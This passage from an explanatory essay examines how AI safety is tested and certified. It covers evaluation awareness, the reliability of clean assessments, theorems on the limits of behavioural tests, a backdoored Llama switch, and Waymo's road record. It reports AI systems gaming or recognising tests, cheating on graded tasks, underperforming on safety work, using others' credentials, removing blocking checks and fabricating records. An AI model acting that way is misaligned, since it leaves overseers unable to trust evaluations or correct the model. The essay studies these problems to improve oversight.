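More commonly, researchers count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, earlier Claude models did so 1% to 3% of the time in audits of their behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 10% to 15% of the time. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives a figure of 20.6% for an experimental model and describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning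 to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. When Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it saw so much evaluation awareness that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

These counts miss anything that a model doesn't write down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* also describes an examination of the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which indicated that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing any sign of this in its written reasoning. For the main case studies in their own audits, researchers at Anthropic picked transcripts in which the model never mentioned an evaluation, but they say this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

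### Tests that make models look worse

The experiment with o3 suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. OpenAI later found a case where a test made models look less safe than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, respects warnings it comes across. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

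All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. If the trained o3 had recognised 83.7% of its tests and behaved perfectly in them, its rate of covert actions in the tests it didn't recognise would have been 2.5%, still about a fifth of the 13% rate before training.

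In the Codex study, what the models thought the test was for mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because the warning then looked like an instruction it should ignore. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

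The study matched tests to real situations only approximately and covered only six models. A test that underrates a model is less dangerous than one that overrates it. But developers who train a model to score better on this test may mostly teach it to guess correctly what the test is for, which would not help real users.

A small experiment on a newer model had the opposite result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result doesn't contradict the Codex study, because the added sentence also hinted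 at what the benchmark measured.

Developers can also create a model that misbehaves mainly when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed, automatically graded tasks. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A test with an obvious grader would make this model look worse than it is in ordinary conversation, but evaluators would need such a test to see how it behaves on graded work.

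### More realistic tests

If models recognise artificial tests, developers can build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, proposes taking recent conversations with a deployed model, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue them. The hospital could do this with last month's messages to the triage assistant.

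But if the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, the patient is no longer there to answer, so someone has to invent her reply. This is a bigger problem for agents, because developers have to simulate every response from the agents' software tools. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal a test even when the conversation is real.

OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) that it can't test exhaustively and that evaluation awareness can make tests either overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. It also says that tests have to become more realistic as models become more capable, since a newer model may see through a test that looked real to an older one. This makes it hard to compare generations, because a new model that fails an old test less often than its predecessor may be safer or may just be better at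 recognising the test.

OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. If these models had recognised every test and behaved perfectly in all of them, the auditors would not have found these failures. An intensive search can therefore still find at least some bad behaviour in current models.

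Anthropic now bases some of its test scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. But the company says in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its measures of this are imperfect.

### What a clean assessment is worth

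In July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, the group behind the injury filter, used the term "assessment reliability" for the chance that an assessment would find misaligned goals if the model had them. Misaligned goals here are aims that conflict with what the developers intended.

Let π be the probability that a model has such goals before the assessment (the "prior"), and r the reliability. Assume there are no false alarms, so a model without misaligned goals always gets a clean result. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model with a clean result has misaligned goals anyway is

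π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π)

Imagine 1,000 models with a prior of 5%, so that 50 of them have misaligned goals. An assessment with 90% reliability catches 45 and passes the other 5, along with the 950 sound models. Of the 955 clean results, 5 are wrong, or about 0.5%. Other values work the same way:

| Prior | Risk left if reliability is 90% | If it is 50% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 18.4% |
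| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.45% |

If an assessment is only 10% reliable, a clean result barely changes the estimated risk, however many tests it includes. A model's ability to recognise tests can lower reliability this far without anyone noticing, because a clean result looks the same whether the assessment was weak or strong.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic overall. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (the statistical term for what Pan calls reliability). METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. These misses show that the assessment could overlook things it was meant to find,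 although mild misbehaviour isn't evidence of misaligned goals.

Researchers can try to measure reliability by planting a goal in a model and asking others to find it. Datamation's *AI Models Can Now Scheme against Creators, OpenAI Study Reveals* describes an exercise at Anthropic in which three of four teams found a planted objective, and only after they gained access to the training data. If testers find 75% of hidden goals, a search that finds nothing would cut a 5% prior probability of a hidden goal to 1.3%. But with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% figure runs from about 19% to 99%. Outside testers who can't see the training data would presumably do worse. Nobody knows whether a planted goal is easier to find than one that arises by accident during training.

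Reliability also falls if developers retrain a model until it passes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* made this objection to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, arguing that developers who keep retraining and testing until a version looks aligned should expect reassuring final results. Suppose an assessment has 50% reliability, and each retraining leaves the misaligned goals in place but gives the model a fresh chance of passing. The model then passes at least one of four rounds 94% of the time, so the whole procedure has a reliability of only 6% and lowers a 5% prior to 4.7%. This case is pessimistic because retraining may actually remove the goals. Littlewood and Wright raised the same objection to repeated tests of reactor software.

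Two independent assessments that each catch 50% of misaligned models would together catch 75%. But the second does not help catch a model that recognises both as tests and behaves well in both.

### When a low prior carries the conclusion

A developer can accept all this and still reasonably conclude that a model is probably safe. If the developer starts with a 0.5% probability that the model is unsafe, a clean result puts the risk below 0.5%, even if the assessment provides almost no evidence. The developer then needs good reasons for starting with such a low probability.

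Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* treats prior expectations and the alignment assessment as two separate claims. It bases the prior expectations on experience with earlier models, on what training rewards, and on how hard it is to produce research models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, the company's August report gives its most formal treatment to misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic also intends to maintain several lines of argument so that its conclusion doesn't depend on realistic tests alone.

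This is a sensible way to argue, because a model's ability to recognise tests doesn't undermine an argument about what training rewards. But the lines of argument aren't fully independent. Anthropic's experience with earlier models came partly from testing them, and it is less reassuring if those models recognised the tests. New evidence, such as the cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models, can also raise the prior.

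Evaluation awareness isn't in itself evidence of deception. A model can notice that a case is artificial and still answer it as it would any other, and in the Codex study, telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Models also seem to have limited ability to disguise their reasoning. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI-led study that tested whether 13 models could alter their chain of thought in specified ways, such as avoiding certain words. They succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, depending on the model. A model that can barely control its reasoning on request would probably struggle to hide a complicated plan in that reasoning.

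That supports reading the chain of thought, but newer models may be better at this than the 13 in the study, the latest of which was GPT-5.2. As Claude Mythos shows, a model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, and it doesn't need to disguise anything to do so. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the OpenAI model released in September 2026, adds that a better score is not the same as better alignment if a model is highly aware of tests and good at evading monitors.

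Strange behaviour can have causes other than hidden goals. OpenAI disclosed that Astra consistently underperformed on safety and alignment tasks compared with tasks that improve AI capabilities. In a November post on Redwood Research's blog, Pan called this concerning but thought ambitious goals were unlikely to be the cause. That same month, her colleagues Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman argued that Google DeepMind's safety reports don't demonstrate its conclusion that its Gemini 4 models are "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm.

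Hidden goals are probably a small part of the hospital's risk. The triage assistant does one narrow job, so a prior well below 5% for misaligned goals seems fair. But the calculation covers only those goals, and an assistant without them can still send a patient home because it misread her message.

Outsiders are starting to check how the most capable models are assessed. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests or internal use have revealed any attempts to do so,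 and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The assessors will see more than ordinary outside testers do, including training data and unreleased models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions.

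## What has been proved about testing, and what can be certified

Several researchers have tried to prove that test results alone can never establish that a model is safe, and that outside assessors therefore need the kind of access OpenAI has promised. Their theorems are easy to overinterpret because each relies heavily on an assumption.

### Policies that pass the same test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats a test as a finite set of histories. A history records everything the tester has sent and the model has answered. A policy gives the probability of each answer after each history. These probabilities can also depend on a signal z, which stands for anything that hints at a test, such as standard wording in the instructions.

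Two policies are indistinguishable under a test if they give every possible set of results the same probability. A policy's indistinguishability set contains all the policies that the test can't distinguish from it. According to the theorem, two policies that agree on every tested history are in the same set even if they differ elsewhere, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

The probability of a test transcript is the product of the chances that the tester sends each message and the policy gives each recorded answer, averaged over z. Policies that agree on the tested histories contribute the same factors, so they give each transcript the same probability. Repeating the test doesn't change this.

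One possible policy for the triage assistant gives everyone sound advice. Another gives the same answers to the 520 test descriptions but sends home anyone who mentions a pharmacy. Both policies get a perfect score on the test. The theorem assumes that training could have produced the second policy. That is plausible for a large network, but the assumption leaves little to prove. The proof doesn't require the model to recognise tests, because the policies may differ only on a subject that the test left out.

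This is the ordinary underdetermination of theory by data. Every apple that has fallen is consistent with a law of gravity that stops working tomorrow. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges the parallel but argues that AI evaluation adds a complication because the model can react to the test. By Bayes' rule, the results don't change the relative odds of two policies that the test can't distinguish. If the pharmacy policy was a thousand times less likely than the sound one before the test, it still is afterwards. The theorem doesn't determine those starting odds, which depend on what training tends to produce.

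It also doesn't contradict the 3/p rule, which assumes that testers draw inputs at random from real use. A large enough random test would probably include some patients who mention a pharmacy. Testers can miss the bad policy if the test leaves out such patients or if the model behaves differently when tested.

### What the Llama demonstration adds

Santos-Grueiro first illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always marked the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoided the lava everywhere, while another took a risky shortcut wherever it saw too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

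He then built a similar switch into Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. He trained it on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was under evaluation and "comply" when told that it was in use. It gave the correct label every time on new prompts.

This shows that ordinary training can install such a switch with little effort. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to answer the objection that training favours simple rules and so wouldn't produce a conditional policy. That answer is weak because he rewarded opposite labels under the two instructions, which made a switch the simplest rule that fit his examples. Training a model only to give good medical advice doesn't favour a switch in this way. The version of Claude that learned to cheat mainly on graded tasks is more relevant, because its behaviour came from training on badly designed tasks.

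The Llama switch also usually failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Across 2,880 cases, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% and neither label in two-thirds.

### How different tests and real use can look

Another result in the same paper is more useful to a hospital. Let I be the information that a model's inputs give it about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), with tests and real use equally common. The probability of any particular behaviour can then differ between tests and real use by at most

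√(2I)

If I is 0.005, failure rates in tests and in real use can differ by up to 10 percentage points. To keep the difference below 0.1 points, I has to be 10,000 times smaller. More realistic tests therefore help, but supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requires tests that look almost exactly like real use.

Developers can't establish this by checking whether the model seems able to tell the two apart. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes models and their evaluators in terms of the inputs they can distinguish. A model that can't distinguish two messages has to answer both in the same way, but a model that can distinguish them is able to do the same. Mahran uses this to prove that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but not that it lacks one, unless the model cooperates. Testing harder doesn't help, though an evaluator who notices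 finer differences might detect the pretence.

In the proof, the model can use any strategy, including perfectly imitating a weaker model, which a real model may not be able to work out how to do. Still, the proof is a reason for developers to control the inputs instead of relying on what the model appears to notice. For example, the hospital could mix test messages into the live queue so that the model has few clues that they are tests.

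Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators also need evidence from inside the model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes a similar case. Two policies that give the same answers may compute them differently. Mahran's argument also limits what this internal evidence can show, because a probe that can't tell two internal states apart can't show that the model treats them alike.

### Behaviour that training makes rare but not impossible

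Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether some input can bring out a behaviour that training has made very unlikely. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a behaviour such as politeness, and write the probability that the model gives to any text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. The theorem requires two conditions:

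- The bad component stays bad. Whatever text comes first, the expected score of its next sentence is at most γ, a negative number.
- The components stay distinguishable. Each new sentence drawn from the bad component is more probable under that component than under the good one. The logarithm of the ratio exceeds β on average, however long the text already is.

For any small ε, there is then an input that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

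(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Text more typical of the bad component raises that component's weight, just as evidence raises the odds of a hypothesis. On average, each sentence multiplies the odds by around e^β or more, so the length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the length needed is 4.9 sentences for a component with a weight of one in a billion and 6.3 for one in a trillion. Training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds less than a sentence and a half.

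Choosing the best of several answers doesn't remove the problem either. If developers generate 1,000 answers and select the best-behaved one, the bound rises by another 1.4 sentences.

Training could even shorten the input. In the experiments, β was about five times higher for a model with safety training than for one without. If training lowers α from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion but raises β from 1 to 5, the bound falls from 8.3 sentences to 4.9. Wolf and colleagues only conjecture that training has this effect in general.

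The abstract applies the result, within this framework, to any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the theorem's conditions are stricter. Suppose a model produces a bad sentence with probability one in a trillion after every input. The behaviour is possible, but no input makes it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because no component of this model stays bad from one sentence to the next.

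Real language models pick up a style or character from earlier text, so the conditions are plausible. For the chat version of Llama 2 13B, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α)/β at three sentences, and the model's behaviour on a measure of agreeableness deteriorated after a similar number. But nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers used separately trained models as stand-ins.

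The theorem gives developers a good reason not to rely on training alone if attackers can type whatever they like. It matters less for the triage assistant, because it doesn't show how often a patient would write such an input by accident. It also covers only a fixed model and its inputs, not a nurse who reads the replies. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) extends the question to outside safeguards by analysing training that leaves every output possible, combined with filters that have limited computing power.

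### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Two of the supporting arguments concern whether anyone can find a safe network and whether anyone can verify that a network is safe.

The first is that safe policies have measure zero, which Yao claims for networks that remain safe under small changes to their inputs. If every possible setting of a network's weights is a point in space, a set of measure zero has no volume, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing in it.

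A network with one weight is a counterexample to the general claim. It multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by the weight w and replaces negative results with zero. Any output above 1 is unsafe. Every w below 0.9 is safe, even for inputs up to 1.1. These weights fill an interval, so the set of safe weights doesn't have measure zero.

The mistake in the proof concerns the safety margin, the distance between a network's inputs and the nearest point where its output becomes unsafe. Yao is right that a tiny change to the weights can usually reduce this margin. But the proof also treats the margin as a continuous function of the weights, so if the margin is larger than required, every sufficiently small change leaves it large enough.

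Yao then extends the claim to networks with a tolerated error rate. This step assumes that every network that meets a loose limit also meets a stricter one, when only the reverse is true. Yao's own simulation is evidence against the extension. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1 in 100. If such policies formed a set of measure zero, the sample should have contained none.

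Even if safe networks were extremely rare among random ones, training might still produce them. Almost no random setting of the weights gives a network that can translate French, but developers train such networks routinely.

The second argument is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a single counterexample can quickly prove that the answer is no. Here, the counterexample is an unsafe output, which proves that a network isn't perfectly safe. coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of them quickly.

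Yao's proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a policy that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy is always safe only if the formula is true for every combination of values, and checking this is coNP-complete. This step is sound. But a policy that isn't always safe fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so its error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ. The proof therefore establishes hardness of verification only for tolerated error rates below 2⁻ᵐ.

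With 20 variables, that limit is about 1 in a million, and a computer can try every input. With 1,000 variables, it is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, far stricter than anyone would require. For looser limits, the hospital can use the 3/p rule, which requires the same number of tests however many variables the network reads. Testing for limits between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million can be expensive but is possible, although Yao calls that range a "death valley" where safety matters but nobody can verify it.

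A particular network may also be easy to verify, even if verifying networks is hard in the worst case. Yao replies that the worst case is what matters, because capable AI systems will seek out the situations in which they fail. That is a reason to worry about the worst input to a network, but it doesn't show that the network itself is among the hardest to check.

Yao also describes a catastrophic behaviour hidden behind a cryptographic trigger. As Yao defines it, the trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so a set of ten random tests would miss it only about one time in 1,000. A much rarer trigger could escape testing, which would be a serious problem if a developer wanted to hide one.

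### Certificates for small changes to an input

Despite these results, developers can prove narrower claims, such as that a program's answer won't change if its input changes only slightly. One method is randomised smoothing, whose standard formula Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019.

Suppose the hospital has a second program that sorts photographs of moles into "harmless" and "suspicious". The developers make many copies of a photograph and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They run the program on every copy and use the majority answer. If a share p of all such noisy copies would get that answer, then it can't change for any altered photograph within a distance

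R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. The distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding colour values.

Altering the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the majority answer from the rest. If a share p of the copies get the majority answer, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre. Any smaller move leaves more than half the cloud on the majority side, so the majority answer stays the same.

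Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "suspicious". By the 3/p rule, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is 1.37. Running 100,000 copies would raise R only to about 2.0. More noise would also raise R if p stayed the same, but it would make the photograph harder to read.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. A radius of 1.37 covers changing one of them from 0 to 1. It doesn't cover making every value 1/255 brighter, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, because those changes add up to a distance of 1.52. A different lamp or camera would change the image much more.

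The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so the program may mistake a dangerous mole for a harmless one and still have that answer certified.

Small changes are harder to define for text. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a patient can describe the same pain in almost entirely different words. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a certificate that measures changes in a numerical representation of the text. The certificate is never wrong, but it can be issued only when a certain inequality holds. In experiments, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. Patients often write short messages, so a hospital might often get no certificate.

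### Proofs about small networks

For a small enough network, developers can prove that no input in a whole region causes a specified failure. Many networks use neurons that turn negative numbers into zero and leave other numbers unchanged. Once we fix which neurons receive positive numbers, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which a computer can check exactly.

Suppose a network computes r(x) − r(x − 1), where r is such a neuron, and its developers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 for x between 0 and 2. A quick method bounds each term separately. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the output is between −1 and 2, which is too loose to prove the 1.5 limit. The developers can then split the problem at x = 1. From 0 to 1 the output is x, and from 1 to 2 it is x − (x − 1) = 1, so it never exceeds 1.

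A network with n neurons, each either active or inactive, can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, so verification can take very long in the worst case. In practice, a verifier can rule out many combinations at once. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used an algorithm called Reluplex to prove properties of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, each with 300 such neurons. The networks took five numbers as input, such as the distance to another aircraft, so their developers could define "safe" exactly.

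The triage assistant is harder on both counts, because it has billions of weights and no exact definition of failure.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way to connect such proofs to harm in the real world. A guaranteed safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee, which its developers produce from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
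- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It can be an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

For an insulin pump controlled by AI, the world model would describe how food, exercise and insulin affect blood sugar. The specification might require that blood sugar never falls below a certain level. The verifier would prove that the pump's doses meet this requirement for every patient and meal the model allows. If the model were right, this proof would be much better than a test on 3,000 patients, because it would also cover combinations of patient and meal that nobody had tried.

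But the guarantee can't be more reliable than the world model. The chance of harmful low blood sugar is at most the chance of it in the model plus the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. If the verifier proves a bound of 1 in a billion but the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong about a patient, the combined bound is still about 1 in 1,000. Evidence about the model has to come from observing patients, so some of the testing problem remains. AI systems that write proofs well could help with the verifier, but they wouldn't remove the need for these observations.

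*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection. The world model only has to describe the effects relevant to the specification, in enough detail for the intended use. Where developers are unsure, they should, if feasible, make the model allow for more outcomes than they expect. This works for an insulin pump if the doses that still count as safe are useful. But if the triage assistant's world model allowed that any message might come from someone having a heart attack, the only safe reply would be to tell the person to call an ambulance.

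Yao objects that nobody can write a complete specification for instructions such as "don't manipulate humans". Christiano had a similar concern in 2018 about defining bad behaviour. The objection is strong for a general chat assistant and much weaker for an insulin pump, because doctors can agree on what level of blood sugar is dangerous. But even for a pump, a specification that covers only low blood sugar would allow a device that never gives insulin.

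Certificates for language-model systems in 2026 covered narrower claims. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* provides machine-checked proofs for 22 types of certificate, including some that cover whether a source supports an answer and whether an agent's action meets stated conditions. A machine-checked proof can still depend on a premise that is false for a given input, as it was for most of the short queries.

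A decision certified as safe against each of two errors separately may also be unsafe when both occur. *CAGE* (2026), a paper on agents that act on data from software tools, proves this for two kinds of input error. Suppose it is safe to send a patient home if her heart rate is at most 100, or at most 90 if she takes a certain drug. Her record shows a rate of 88 and no drug. If only the heart rate could be wrong, by up to 5, it is at most 93, which is safe without the drug. If only the drug entry could be wrong, 88 is still below 90. But if both could be wrong, her heart rate may be 93 when the limit is 90, so developers have to certify safety against both errors together.

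The hospital could get a modest guarantee by placing a simple program between the assistant and the patient. Patients would tick boxes for ten warning signs, and the program would block any advice to stay at home if any box was ticked. The developers could check all 1,024 combinations of ticked and empty boxes. The guarantee wouldn't cover a patient who leaves the chest pain box empty but writes that it felt like someone was sitting on her.

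## Driverless cars: evidence gathered on the road

Nobody has proved that a car can drive itself safely through a city, because a proof would need a mathematical model of everything that cyclists, children and delivery vans might do. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, nevertheless carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, using software that relies heavily on machine learning. US safety standards didn't require a proof. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that the federal vehicle standards don't address automated driving, so a car could meet all of them and still drive into a wall. Most of the public evidence that Waymo's cars are safe comes from their record on the road.

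### How many miles a proof would take

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no more deadly. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure follows from the 3/p rule used for aircraft and reactor software, with miles in place of tests. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

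It takes much longer to show that the cars are safer than people. If H is the human death rate per mile and λ the cars' true rate, the number of miles is about

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Cars that are 20% safer than people need 11 billion miles. Cars that are 5% safer need 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles:

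| What the miles should show | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't show that driverless cars are safe before they go on sale. They recommended pilot schemes, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

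By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, just short of RAND's minimum of 275 million for deaths. They drove about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. But the formula requires the most miles when the improvement is small. If the cars' true death rate were 95% below the human one, they would have an 86% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a few hundred million miles can provide a lot of evidence about a fleet that is far safer than people.

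All of these figures depend on the assumption that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list post in which Lorenzo Strigini, who worked with Littlewood on failure-free software, states this assumption explicitly. Waymo changes its software regularly, so its total combines miles driven by many versions.

### Waymo's record

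Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance there. It counts every crash in which another vehicle, a person or an object touched a Waymo in traffic, whether the Waymo was moving or stopped and whoever was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

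| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404 for human drivers. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell from an expected 93 to 7. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, against an expected 13, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

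Waymo says deaths alone are still too rare for a comparison, so it counts them together with serious injuries. It also leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little, and none of the cities where it operates gets much snow.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. An earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered the first 7.14 million, in which the cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. The rate is now 0.67. Chance could easily explain the increase, because the earlier figure rests on only three crashes.

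### Is the human benchmark fair?

Andrew Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Kalra and Paddock had already warned that nobody knows the exact crash rate for human drivers, because people don't report every crash. Human driving also changes over time. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better.

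Waymo raises its benchmark for human drivers' injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The choice of city affects the result more. Waymo's injury rate is slightly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark in San Francisco is 2.7 times as high. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be 73%.

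A more basic objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, and a passenger might prefer to compare Waymo with a sober one. Waymo says it can't calculate a separate rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure that 41% of fatal crashes involve drunk driving. Removing 41% of the 58 expected serious crashes would still leave about 34, more than ten times Waymo's three.

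The count of three serious crashes could be too low. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get one in time. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

Other kinds of data support the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for the whole driving population and 90% lower than for recent car models with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re led this line of research, but in collaboration with Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, across all the companies that report to the regulator. Because it doesn't use mileage,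 it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but the mix is consistent with the large reduction at intersections. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, and none of these objections implies an error nearly that large.

### Passing stopped school buses

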